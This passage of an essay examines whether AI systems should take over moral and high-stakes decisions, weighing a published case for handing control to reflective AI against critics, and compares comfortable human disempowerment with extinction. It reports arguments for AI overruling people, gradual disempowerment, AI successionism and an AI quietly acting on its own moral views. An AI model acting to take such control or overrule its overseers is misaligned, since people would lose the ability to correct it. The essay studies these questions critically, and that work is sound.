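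The third AdviceAI experiment suggests that such an adviser would have to withhold its verdict, because people given a recommendation with good reasons may just take the recommendation. But many users want a clear answer, and conversations get more approval than average when a chatbot could take over the person's judgment. A company that sold an adviser that only asked questions might lose customers to a competitor whose adviser gave answers. Questions can also steer people. If the adviser asked the daughter only about her career, she could reach the conclusion it favoured and believe she had got there alone.

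Researchers could test both Vallor's worry and the reply to it in one trial. They could give one group an AI adviser that answers moral questions, a second group an AI adviser that asks questions instead, and a third group no adviser. After six months, all three groups would work through unfamiliar dilemmas without AI. The hard part would be agreeing on how to score their answers.

### How good is AI's moral reasoning?

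Enoch's argument supports deferring to AI only where AI judges better than the person asking. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested six language models from 2024 and early 2025 on five tasks, including picking out the morally important features of a story, weighing them, and identifying what else they would need to know. They paired the models' answers with human answers, and 590 people judged which in each pair was better.

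On 12 stories from earlier research, every model did at least as well as the human answers on every task. GPT-4o was best at spotting what mattered, with a score that implies it would beat the human answer about 58% of the time. Kilov and colleagues then wrote 12 new stories that buried the important details among irrelevant ones, and used a new group of judges. On these stories, three of the six models did significantly worse than people at spotting what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a score that implies it would beat the human answer about 41% of the time.

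The researchers compared the models with the best of several human answers to each story, so a typical person might have done worse. More surprisingly, professional moral philosophers did no better than the other people, even though the researchers had picked the best of their answers too. Either expertise in moral philosophy doesn't help much with such stories, or it does help and ordinary judges can't recognise it. Both possibilities are a problem for anyone who hopes to identify moral experts, human or artificial.

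The philosopher Seth Lazar, a co-author, has since defended AI's moral reasoning against sceptics. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined a test in which philosophers had listed what a good analysis of each moral dilemma should include. Three leading models of the time covered only about 70% of the philosophers' points when they wrote free-form analyses, but 84–89% when they wrote lists, as the philosophers had done. They also raised many considerations that the philosophers had left out.

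This shows that the models know a great deal about what can matter morally, but it is less informative about their judgment. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much weaker model, covered 86% of the philosophers' points in its lists, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but only 54% in its free-form analyses. Listing considerations is evidently much easier than deciding which should settle the matter. Zhu and Lazar treat the two as different tasks, and they mention other research in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%.

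Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveys 69 evaluations of AI moral competence. In nearly all of them, researchers had already selected the morally relevant facts. Only one gave a model raw information to sort through, and three tested whether models recognise that they need to know more. According to the survey, models understand moral concepts much better than they act on them.

A model could produce good moral arguments without any stable commitments behind them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes how Haas and colleagues separate moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them for the right reasons). They call the risk of mistaking an imitation for the real ability the "facsimile problem". According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, current language models lack moral competence if it also requires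 motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

Whether this matters depends on what people use the AI for. An AI that only imitates moral reasoning can still remind the daughter of something she overlooked, and she can judge for herself whether it matters. The imitation is a bigger problem if she follows the AI's verdict or lets it act, because she then depends on its reasoning being sound in cases she hasn't checked. People also choose which facts to include when they describe a dilemma. If she doesn't think to mention that her father goes quiet whenever she talks about moving, even a perfect adviser can't take it into account.

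Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, and some of the weaknesses may already have shrunk. But 52 of the 69 evaluations compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, usually one supplied by people. Such a test can show that a model agrees with people. If the model had better moral judgment than people, the test would count its improvements as mistakes.

### The case for a hand-off

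In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of a utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The blogger accepts that this handoff would disempower people in some sense and says the best future involves that disempowerment.

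The argument starts from the claim that AI could be better than people at answering moral questions. Evolution shaped humans without regard for morality, whereas developers can build AI systems to be compassionate and honest, with no obvious limit on how compassionate or honest the systems can be. The systems could also become much more intelligent than people and decide much faster. Bentham's Bulldog thinks rapid technological progress will force someone to make difficult decisions quickly, such as how to divide resources in space or prevent small groups from destroying a civilisation.

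These decisions depend on moral questions that philosophers haven't settled. Under totalism, a population is better the more total welfare it contains. Under critical-level theories, adding a life is good only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. Suppose one population has 1,000 people with a welfare of 1 each, and another has 10 people with a welfare of 50 each. Under totalism, the large population is better, by 1,000 to 500. With a threshold of 5, the small one is better, because it scores 10 × (50 − 5) = 450 and the large one scores 1,000 × (1 − 5) = −4,000. A future that is ideal under one theory can be terrible under the other, and a civilisation that followed the wrong theory as it spread through space would repeat the mistake on an enormous scale.

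Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people will get such questions right. Nearly every past society did something we now consider monstrous, such as routinely torturing prisoners, so it would be surprising if ours were an exception. For example, people might neglect huge numbers of digital minds, just as they now mostly ignore the suffering of wild animals. Telling them about the mistake may not help, because many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong still eat it.

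The essay argues for AI systems that reflect on morality and change their values accordingly, rather than systems that preserve ours. If the ancient Egyptians had made their values permanent, we would consider it a disaster, and our descendants might say the same about us. But if nobody makes our values permanent, they will drift over long periods anyway, perhaps towards whatever spreads most easily. The future would therefore probably look alien to us with or without a hand-off to AI, so the essay doesn't treat that as an objection to one. Reflection at least offers some hope that the future would also be good.

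If there are objective moral truths, the AI systems should find them and act on them. If there aren't, they should work out a compromise between the views people would hold after careful thought. In the essay's example, half of people end up as totalists, 30% hold that what matters is how we affect particular people, and 20% accept a critical-level theory. The systems would then make decisions as if these views held proportional seats in a parliament.

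Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on such a compromise would have less than 10% of the value of an optimal one, and that a world guided by no particular moral view would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. An unguided world would then have less than 1% of the value of an optimal one. Taken literally, these guesses imply that a 2% chance of an optimal world and a 98% chance of a worthless one would be better than a guaranteed unguided world. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend such a gamble, and thinks that giving control to misaligned AI would be extremely bad. But the guesses make almost any human-run future look like a failure, so someone who finds them implausible has much less reason to want a hand-off to AI.

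The essay sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions:

- There is strong evidence that the AI systems are aligned and have no hidden plans. It could come from consistently good behaviour when they had a real chance to misbehave, or from examining their inner workings.
- They are good at philosophy and want to find the truth. People could survey professional philosophers about this or design tests.
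- They remain willing to revise their values and don't want to fix them permanently without a very strong reason.
- Their preferences are coherent and change only for good reasons, which isn't true of current systems.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions in question, and vastly more intelligent than people before they take over most of them.
- They have done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and people have spent a period making major decisions in consultation with them.

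Control might pass to AI systems gradually, if they gained political rights and came to outnumber human voters, much as each generation takes over from the last. People could also keep control of the solar system and a generous share of resources, while AI systems decided what happened in the rest of the universe. To stop a company or government from using the hand-off to seize power, the world could require AI systems from several developers to agree on a plan. An early hand-off should include a legal procedure for people to take power back.

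Bentham's Bulldog also considers leaving humans in charge with AI advisers, and thinks this would be worse than letting the AI decide once the AI is clearly better at it. A beginner who could veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would only make him play worse. People would also be most likely to reject the AI's advice where they were most attached to their mistakes.

### Choosing as part of a good life

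Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* opposes deferring to AI even when its advice is excellent. The title comes from a 2024 internet joke about teenagers who ask the chatbot Claude what to do all day, which some people then began to act out. The essay argues that people develop judgment and become who they are by making choices, including bad ones, so a good life isn't a set of outcomes that somebody else could deliver. It still takes seriously the case for deference, which is that people neglect large numbers of distant victims, have confused moral intuitions, fail to coordinate and often don't even satisfy their own preferences.

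Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* bases a similar argument on Adam Smith, who thought people judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. They acquire this habit by dealing with others, and it works only if they do the imagining themselves. The author, a father of two young children, is happy to use AI to explain why the ocean is salty. But when a child asks why he can't take a toy from a friend who has two, the father would rather fumble for an answer himself, because he and the child both learn from the attempt.

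This argument is persuasive about private life, but weaker where someone else suffers from the mistake. The doctor may grow as a person by making her own decision, but a mistake could give the patient a worse death, which can't be undone. The argument also has less force for decisions that hardly anyone makes now. Most people will never help decide how to use another galaxy, so they would lose no practice if AI decided it. If people handed over only such decisions, they could still make all their own choices about children, friendships and careers.

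The limits might be hard to maintain in practice. Decisions about energy, medicine or war are high-stakes too, and they determine which private choices people have. Citizens also exercise moral judgment together, by arguing about the laws they live under. *Live by the Claude* adds that a society where everyone follows the same decision rule becomes fragile, because people no longer try different things and learn from the results.

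Suppose 1,000 people each have a 70% chance of judging a yes-or-no moral question correctly, independently of one another. About 700 will get it right, so the majority will almost certainly be right. If they all defer to one AI system that is right 90% of the time, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 are wrong and nobody objects. Real people's moral errors are far from independent, though. In many past societies, nearly everyone accepted slavery, and Bentham's Bulldog could say that a majority vote in those societies would only have confirmed the mistake.

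### Who could check the judge?

The comparison with Carlsen works because chess games have clear results, so a beginner who understands none of his moves can still see that he wins. Ethics has no comparable result by which to judge an AI system, and the essay leaves most of this problem to a later instalment. It suggests that once people have some assurance that a system is good at philosophy, they could ask it whether its conclusions are objectively right.

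Howell's reply about track records helps somewhat, since people could test the system on questions they can judge and trust it on the rest. But the case for handing moral decisions to AI depends on decisions where the AI would disagree with nearly everyone, and good judgment about promises to uncles may be weak evidence of good judgment about insect welfare. Agreement between systems from different companies wouldn't add much evidence either if they had all learned from similar texts.

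History might provide a somewhat better test. Researchers could train a model only on texts from before 1700, for example, and see whether it concluded that slavery was wrong even though most of those texts did not. If it did, it would have shown some ability to improve on the morality it had learned. But the researchers would still be judging the model by present-day values, and handing moral questions to AI is meant to let it go beyond those values.

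People can also follow arguments that they couldn't have come up with. If an AI system explained why insects matter and people found the argument sound, they could make the decision themselves instead of deferring. Bentham's Bulldog would answer that they often wouldn't act on the argument, as the example of meat shows. A hand-off would therefore make the most difference when people can't follow the AI's reasons, or when they follow them but refuse to act. In the first case they can't check whether the AI is right, and in the second the AI would be overruling them.

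The conditions also conflict somewhat. People are supposed to verify the AI's values before the hand-off, but the AI must be free to change them afterwards. Testing its present values can't guarantee where its reflection will lead, so people would have to assess how well it reflects, which is even harder. OpenAI found that a model's ethical doubts were associated with worse work on some safety research, which suggests a practical version of the problem. An AI that quietly acts on its own moral views might be more reflective than an obedient one, but people would find it harder to trust.

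### If the hand-off was a mistake

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that a hand-off could lock in the AI's errors, but points out that humans have also kept harmful institutions in place for very long periods. Keeping power in human hands is therefore not automatically the cautious option. This is a fair point, especially if important decisions can't wait.

Handing control to AI is still harder to reverse than keeping it. People who keep control this year can hand it over next year, but if they hand it over this year, they can get it back only if the AI systems give it up or people are still able to take it. A legal procedure for taking it back would not be enough, because people would also have to notice that something had gone wrong. If Vallor is right, that ability would fade with disuse. After two generations of AI making the major moral decisions, people might still have the legal right to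 object but have little idea which decisions were wrong.

A mistake about whether digital minds are conscious would be particularly bad. The essay suggests that a good future might contain enormous numbers of happy digital minds, and argues that because there would be so many, they matter more than humans' loss of political influence. If these minds felt nothing, people would have given up that influence for beings that gained nothing from it. But the harm could be just as vast if the minds did feel and people kept control and ignored them, so neither side can avoid the question by being cautious.

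### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Bentham's Bulldog's case depends heavily on the predictions that AI will become much better than people at moral judgment, that people will be able to tell, and that they will ignore good advice if they stay in charge. The last prediction is the easiest to study, and if people with AI advisers decided as well as AI alone, most of the reason for a hand-off would disappear. People do ignore moral arguments, but they have also abolished slavery and given women the vote, partly because of such arguments. Bentham's Bulldog grants that human decisions have improved but doubts that they will improve fast enough.

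No such finding would satisfy the Cosmos Institute. Suppose an AI system were always right, everyone could verify it, and people could take back control whenever they liked. Bentham's Bulldog would let it make the major decisions, while *Live by the Claude* would still object that even perfect results leave people undeveloped if they haven't worked to reach them. This disagreement is about values. The two sides differ over how much autonomy contributes to well-being, whether people may refuse to do what is right when the decision affects others, and how much the interests of possible future minds count against the wishes of people alive now.

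They have more reason to agree about the near future. Even under Bentham's Bulldog's plan, people would have to judge whether an AI system reasons well about morality before giving it power, and they would make major decisions alongside it for some time. They could do neither competently if they were already used to accepting whatever advice seemed good enough.

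## Would surviving without control be as bad as extinction?

If handing decisions to AI went wrong, people might live on comfortably under systems they could no longer overrule. Some researchers consider this as bad as extinction because they count the loss of everything the future could have contained, as well as what happens to people alive at the time. People who weigh these things differently may consider it far less bad, or not a catastrophe at all.

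### Counting the lost future

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. He expected most people to think the opposite.

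Bostrom estimates that Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives if a billion people lived on it at a time, for about a hundred years each, over a billion years. If extinction killed the roughly eight billion people alive today, they would be fewer than one in a million of the lives lost, and the rest would be lives that never began. Bostrom assumes that lives are usually good, that their value adds up, and that a life counts equally whenever it takes place and whether or not the person exists yet.

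Parfit didn't consider an outcome in which nobody dies but people permanently lose control to AI systems. If that destroyed 99% of the future's possible value, it would be almost as bad as extinction on Bostrom's assumptions, because extinction would destroy 100%. The eight billion deaths from extinction would hardly affect the comparison. But if powerless people and their descendants kept 70% of the possible value, extinction would destroy more than three times as much. The answer therefore depends mostly on how good life without control would be.

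Few people reason like Parfit without prompting. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked British participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that killed 80% of people, and one that killed everyone. Among those who ranked these outcomes in that order from best to worst, 23% thought the difference between the second and third was greater than the difference between the first and second. This rose to 50% in a group asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% in a group told that survivors would have a very long future, better than today in every conceivable way.

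Many people, then, think extinction is worse when it prevents a better future. They may well also regret losing a wonderful future even if nobody died, but the experiment didn't include a future in which people survive without control.

### Surviving and flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell have a simple model that separates failing to survive from surviving badly. In *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2026), the expected value of the future is roughly

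*S* × *F*.

*S*, for "surviving", is the chance that we get through this century without a near-total loss of value. *F*, for "flourishing", is how good the future would be on average if we do, as a share of the best feasible future. Suppose *S* is 0.8 and *F* is 0.1. Their product is then 0.08. Adding 0.1 to *S* raises the product by 0.01, to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Adding 0.1 to *F* instead raises it by 0.08, to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, a gain eight times as large.

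Improving *F* might also be much harder. MacAskill guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival, and that this roughly cancels its advantage of being more neglected.

In this model, a future counts as a failure to survive if it is worth less than 0.1% of the best feasible one, even if people are still alive. Obsolescence that leaves the future nearly worthless therefore lowers *S*, as extinction does. Comfortable obsolescence counts as surviving with less value, so it lowers *F*. MacAskill admits that it is unintuitive to split AI takeovers between the two categories. But he finds the line between human-controlled and other futures very blurry, and he doesn't think a future without human control would have to be worthless.

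To see how this affects priorities, suppose, using invented numbers, that *S* is 0.8 and that people who survive are equally likely to keep control or to become comfortably obsolete. Someone who values self-government might assign an *F* of 0.02 to the obsolete future and 0.18 to the self-governed one. Someone who expects AI systems to make better decisions, as Bentham's Bulldog does, might assign 0.12 to the obsolete future and 0.08 to the self-governed one. Both people start with an average *F* of 0.1.

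| Who is judging | Expected value now | If people were certain to survive | If survivors were certain to keep control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who values self-government | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.144 |
| Someone who trusts AI's decisions more | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.064 |

The first person would see more value in preventing comfortable obsolescence than in removing every risk to survival, while the second would think that preventing it makes the future worse. They disagree only about how good each kind of future is, and the model can't show who is right.

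Even a delightful obsolescence could count as failing to survive if the best feasible future is big enough. Bostrom estimates that a civilisation that spread through space and ran minds on computers could support at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. A humanity that stayed on Earth for a billion years would have only 10¹⁶, or one part in 10³⁶. If AI systems created nothing of value in the rest of the universe, this future would be far below the 0.1% threshold, however happy the people on Earth were.

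Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) lists permanent disempowerment next to extinction as a failure to survive. It also says that a future could be wonderful compared with today and still fall far short of what is possible. But the people on Earth in this example might have lost their influence and be better off than we are in every other way. Someone who finds it absurd to group them with the dead has a reason to doubt that value adds up without limit.

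MacAskill also argues that a world that needs saving from extinction is probably badly run in other ways. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of existential catastrophe and an *F* of 0.19, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an *F* of 0.01. The expected *F* is 0.1. If someone then prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the chance that they live in the badly run world rises to 95%, and the expected *F* falls to 0.019. A society that barely escaped an engineered plague might be equally careless about keeping control of its AI systems, so people who save it from extinction may still face a high risk of obsolescence.

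### What would a comfortable life lack?

To estimate how good a powerless life would be, we need a theory of well-being, an account of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually follow Parfit in dividing these theories into three groups.

Imagine a woman called Ines who lives in 2100, in a city that AI systems run well. She is healthy, has close friends and sings in a choir. Every spring she votes for a council whose decisions no longer change anything.

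According to hedonists, only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. If Ines enjoys her life, she lacks nothing, and if her powerlessness upsets her, only the upset is bad for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a soul who can choose between eighty years of fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, which feels very faint pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. On the simplest kind of hedonism, the oyster's life is better if it is long enough. Many people would refuse it at any length, and some hedonists also care about the kind of pleasure. John Stuart Mill held that some pleasures, such as reading Shakespeare, are more valuable than any amount of the lower kind. If obsolete people lost interest in the higher pleasures, Mill could object that an extremely long and pleasant future wouldn't make up for it, though he would have less to object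 to in a pleasure like Ines's choir.

On desire theories, Ines's life goes well if she gets what she wants. If she wants her vote to matter and it doesn't, her life is worse even if she never finds out. If she has no such wish, she has lost nothing. This becomes a problem when AI systems can influence what people want. Parfit imagined a free, highly addictive drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another dose every morning. If satisfying more desires always made a life better, people would have a reason to become addicted. By the same reasoning, an AI system would improve Ines's life just by giving her a new craving every morning and satisfying it by noon.

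Desire theorists can reply that desires about one's life as a whole should have priority. But people may lack such desires because they have never known anything else. *Well-Being* gives the example of a monk who grew up in a monastery and turns down work as a gardener or cook because he has no idea what either would be like. Ines's grandchildren might turn down self-government for the same reason. We could instead ask what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. If some still didn't care about politics, a theory based on informed desires would give no reason to think they were missing anything.

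Objective-list theorists believe that some things are good for people even if people don't want them. Their lists often include knowledge and friendship, and may include achievement or autonomy. Ines has friends and can learn whatever she likes, but she has no part in governing her city. If the list includes self-government, her life is worse for lacking it.

The lists don't come with agreed weights, so we can't use them to measure how much worse a life without control is, but experience suggests the difference is limited. Many people already live under governments they can't vote out, and most of us would call that an injustice without calling their lives nearly worthless. Ines may lose more than they do, since no revolt could succeed and nobody needs her cooperation. But her friendships and her singing are as good for her as they would be for someone whose vote counted.

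### The experience machine and its critics

The best-known argument that a pleasant life can lack something important comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In the version he published in 1989, a machine can give you any experiences for the rest of your life. You could seem to write a great poem or bring about world peace, and you would forget plugging in. Friendly aliens maintain the machines and offer them to everybody, so nobody needs you to stay outside. If only experiences mattered, you should accept. But in a 2014 study by Dan Weijers, 84% of participants refused an earlier version of the offer.

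Nozick thought we refuse because we want to do things, not just feel as if we are doing them. Ines doesn't live in a simulation, but when she votes, she feels as if she is governing when she isn't. If Nozick is right, that part of her life is worth less than it seems to her.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives several reasons to distrust people's refusals to enter the machine. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's study seemed to ignore the conditions of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. People also tend to prefer whatever situation they are already in. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by telling participants that they were already in such a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. Only 13% chose to leave when told that their real life was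 in a prison, and only about half did when the story didn't describe their real life. When Weijers asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine, 55% chose the machine.

This bias also makes it harder to judge obsolescence. People today may reject it partly because they are used to having some influence. People who grew up without any might likewise reject self-government because they were used to being looked after. Neither group's preference would be good evidence about which life is better.

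Another experiment suggests that people dislike the machine partly because it cuts them off from the world. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven offered people a pill that made them feel wonderful but left their perception of the world intact, 53% chose the pill, compared with 29% for the machine. Obsolescence would also leave people in the real world with their families, so the 84% who refused Nozick's machine might object much less to obsolescence.

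To isolate the value of influence, we could compare two towns. In the first, the council's votes decide what happens. In the second, an AI system decides everything, and the council's votes have happened to match its decisions every time. Everything else is the same, including how people feel. Hedonists have to say that life is equally good in both towns. Most people would probably prefer the first, but they give up nothing by choosing it, so even someone who was 99% sure of hedonism should choose it just in case hedonism is wrong.

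Researchers would learn more by making the first town worse and seeing when people changed their minds. People might accept slower buses in return for a real vote, but perhaps not shorter lives for their children. None of these experiments measured such a trade-off, and we would need to measure it to say how much value obsolescence destroys.

### If nobody needs your help

Ines might also miss being useful. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if they had built superintelligent AI safely and used it well. In this "post-instrumental" condition, nobody would need human effort for any practical purpose.

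Bostrom isn't very worried about the end of paid work, which he calls "shallow redundancy". He thinks people could fill their lives with things like art, sport, nature and conversation if their culture prepared them for it. "Deep redundancy" is harder to live with, because machines would also make much of what people do for themselves pointless. In a review of *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) describes how tiny robots could exercise your body while you slept, and AI could edit new skills into your brain without study. The Independent quotes Bostrom's suggestion that parents might be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting".

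Bostrom is still optimistic because he thinks people could have intense pleasures and experiences of great beauty, and that AI could design challenges that fully used their abilities. He also discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life has to produce something of value. People whose efforts were entirely redundant could not do that, but Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough for them to love and appreciate the good things around them. Hammerton finds this plausible but points out that Bostrom neither defends his theory of meaning against its rivals nor explains how to weigh a loss of meaning against a gain in pleasure.

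Some activities would still have a point because it matters who does them. Parents value a drawing because their child made it. According to Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, Bostrom also suggests that a friend could give you a purpose by asking for something that only you can do. A couple might want a wedding speech from you even if an AI could write a better one.

Being redundant is also different from being powerless. The owner of a perfectly run estate may have no useful work to do there but can still decide to turn the golf course into a forest. People in a deep utopia could keep this kind of authority, so the book deals mostly with one half of obsolescence, being unneeded, and less with the other, having no influence. Redundancy and powerlessness may be hard to separate, though. If AI systems also made better decisions than people, deciding would become another activity that people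 did only for its own sake.

Ankit Mishra (2026) is much more pessimistic in *Obsolescence without hostility*. Mishra argues that scarcity has historically forced people to take part in society, which gave them roles and, through those roles, recognition and purpose. If AI systems outperform people at production, government and creative work, human action stops making a difference to what happens. Optimisation also removes the differences between people's functions, because everyone ends up with whatever works best. Mishra calls the result "extinction by success" and doubts that people could replace what they had lost just by choosing their own meaning.

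This may be right about how most people have found a purpose, but they might still be able to find one in another way. Grandparents, amateur musicians and people with inherited wealth often live meaningful lives without contributing much to the economy. But they usually have someone who needs them, and that need could weaken if AI became a better friend or carer than they are.

The word "extinction" is also too strong. Someone whose life has lost much of its meaning may still love her friends and enjoy breakfast, and would usually rather live than die. None of the three theories of well-being implies that a comfortable, powerless life is nearly as bad for the person living it as an early death. Comfortable obsolescence comes close to being as bad as extinction only when we compare it with all the value the future might have contained.

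### When extinction is clearly worse

Some people don't think it is a loss if a possible life never begins. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* describes the intuition that we should make people happy rather than make happy people. Person-affecting views build on this intuition and hold that something can be bad only if it is bad for someone. The 10¹⁶ possible people then don't count, because they would never exist to be harmed. Extinction would still kill eight billion people, while comfortable obsolescence would take away their influence but not their lives. Extinction is therefore far worse on such a view, unless it happened painlessly because people stopped having children.

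Ordinary people also seem to focus on the victims. When Schubert and colleagues described catastrophes that sterilized people instead of killing them, 47% of the British participants judged the difference between the 80% and 100% catastrophes to be the greater one, twice the share in the original version. The increase among Americans was smaller and not statistically significant.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that about two thirds of participants in the United States, and 70% in China, would consider extinction within a century bad. Between 21% and 27% thought it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, humanity's failure in its duty to protect future generations, and people dying in pain. A comfortable obsolescence would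 involve no such deaths, and some of that progress, such as libraries and orchestras, would remain. It is less clear whether humanity would have met its duty to future generations, since parents who left their children safe but powerless would have protected them only in part.

Survivors may also regain control. Bostrom argues that because we may be badly mistaken about what is valuable, we should preserve our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. Extinction would certainly end that ability, but obsolete people might regain it even if they thought they had lost it permanently. Suppose they had a 5% chance of regaining control and achieving everything they otherwise would have. On Bostrom's way of counting, that chance alone would be worth 5 × 10¹⁴ lives, tens of thousands of times the number of people alive today. Even someone who cares mainly about the distant future therefore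 has a strong reason to prefer survival without control to extinction, unless recovery is practically impossible or the survivors' world contains terrible suffering.

### When extinction might not be worse

People who hold suffering-focused views give special priority to preventing suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering traces such views to Buddhist ethics, among other traditions, and quotes the 8th-century philosopher Shantideva's call to "dispel the pains of all". In the strictest version, strong negative utilitarianism, only suffering counts, so no amount of happiness can make up for it. On that view, an empty world would be better than any world with pain in it, and a comfortable humanity whose AI systems ran on billions of suffering digital minds would be much worse than human extinction.

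Many people accept a weaker idea, the procreation asymmetry. They think we have a strong reason not to create a miserable person but no comparable reason to create a happy one. If we simply apply this to the whole future, every new generation seems to be a risk with no possible benefit. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, draws on earlier work arguing that the asymmetry does not support anti-natalism, the view that people should stop having children.

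Human extinction might not reduce suffering. Wild animals would still starve and be eaten, and *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* notes that this counts against extinction if only humans could ever stop it. People would suffer as they died, and AI systems that killed everyone might also create minds that suffer. Writers with suffering-focused views give strong reasons against trying to cause extinction, and recommend working to reduce suffering in whatever future comes.

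On a different argument, near-worthless survival could be worse than extinction even by the standards of people who want as many good lives as possible. If a disease killed all humans and left other species alone, another intelligent species might evolve while the Earth was still habitable. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that one would build a civilisation. If AI systems instead kept a few powerless humans alive and used every other resource for something worthless, no other species would get that chance. Bostrom is more doubtful that a new intelligent species would appear, and warns that it might not have the qualities we value.

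### Would happy AI successors make up for it?

AI systems might also use those resources well. *A Solved World* criticises *Deep Utopia* for leaving out how non-human minds would fare, since they would probably be most of such a future's population. Bostrom defines "humanity" broadly enough to include AI systems from Earth, but whether we should welcome them is a separate question.

Some people would welcome AI even as a replacement for humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls them "AI successionists" and reports on an invitation-only symposium about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI that would deserve to take humanity's place. One speaker, former member of Congress Brad Carson, disagreed and said that AI could just be a tool that helps humans flourish.

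If the value of separate lives can be added together, the successionists have a powerful argument. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that AI successors would have 10⁵² good lives gives an expected 10⁴³, which makes anything that could happen to 10¹⁶ humans look negligible. But by the same calculation, successors would be worth having even if their arrival killed everyone alive today. People who reject that conclusion can't use the calculation alone as a reason to accept obsolescence.

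The successors' happiness also wouldn't compensate the people who had lost their influence. If a landlord evicts a family and a happier family moves in, total happiness in the building may rise, but the first family gets nothing for losing its home. Comfortable obsolescence is milder than eviction, more like a family keeping its home but losing its say in how the building is run. Someone who cares about both total happiness and the people affected might accept comfortable obsolescence if the humans were well off.

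Bostrom discusses another way to judge successors, from the philosopher Robert Adams. Adams sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes the search for knowledge, the arts, a more just society and the lives of our children and grandchildren. On this view, the project's value depends partly on how each stage grows out of the one before, as well as on how happy people are at each stage. AI systems that continued human science and music, and cared about the people who began them, could belong to this project. Equally happy systems with no connection to anything people had cared about would be starting a different one. Even if AI systems did continue the human project, people might feel that they were only watching something they used to take part in.

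*Why I am not a successionist* bases its objection to AI succession on a preference for one's own kind, similar to preferring one's family to strangers with the same qualities. It doesn't claim that only biological humans have moral value, and agrees that such a definition would be hard to justify. *Alignment and succession* includes a reply to such arguments. If everyone may simply pursue their own desires, AI researchers may build powerful AI because they want to, and the AI may then take over because it wants to. Gradual disempowerment could even happen without violating anyone's property rights.

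A preference for one's own kind is a better reason for not creating successors than for mistreating them once they exist. A couple may decide against a third child because they want more time for the two they have, and this wrongs nobody. Once the third child is born, they can't give it less food because they never wanted it. If people created digital minds that could suffer or flourish, they would owe those minds decent treatment, and perhaps some say in how society treats them. People could recognise these obligations without handing over every decision.

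## What could keep decisions in human hands?

There are many proposals for keeping some decisions in human hands, from new statistics to a ban on autonomous weapons. Few have been tried, and in January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues wrote that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### Measuring human influence

A government that wants to protect people's influence first has to know whether that influence is shrinking. For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For the state, they suggest tracking how complex legislation is, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it, and how much elections still influence policy.

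Most related figures measure the use of AI rather than the decisions it makes. The US Census Bureau has asked businesses since 2023 whether they use AI, but a firm that uses it to tidy emails gives the same answer as one that lets it set prices. METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic comes closer, but it covers only one kind of work at one company.

AI's share of GDP could understate how much AI decides, because prices fall when AI takes over a service. Suppose a town spends $200,000 a year on contract reviews by lawyers and $300,000 on everything else. AI then takes over all the reviews at a hundredth of the price, and residents spend the savings on things that people make. AI now accounts for $2,000 of the town's $500,000, or 0.4%, although it makes every judgment about contracts.

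The number of corporate decisions attributed to AI depends on who is considered the decision-maker. The analysts in Anthropic's trial had the final say over every choice, so a survey would have recorded no decisions by AI, even though the agent may have settled most of them. Companies could copy the trial by occasionally randomising which of two acceptable options their AI recommends and recording how often the final decision changes with the recommendation. This would work for routine choices but not for a one-off decision such as a merger.

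Complex legislation is an ambiguous sign that humans are losing control of decisions. Tax codes were hard to understand long before AI, and a one-line law could hand decisions to an AI system by letting it grant licences "in the public interest".

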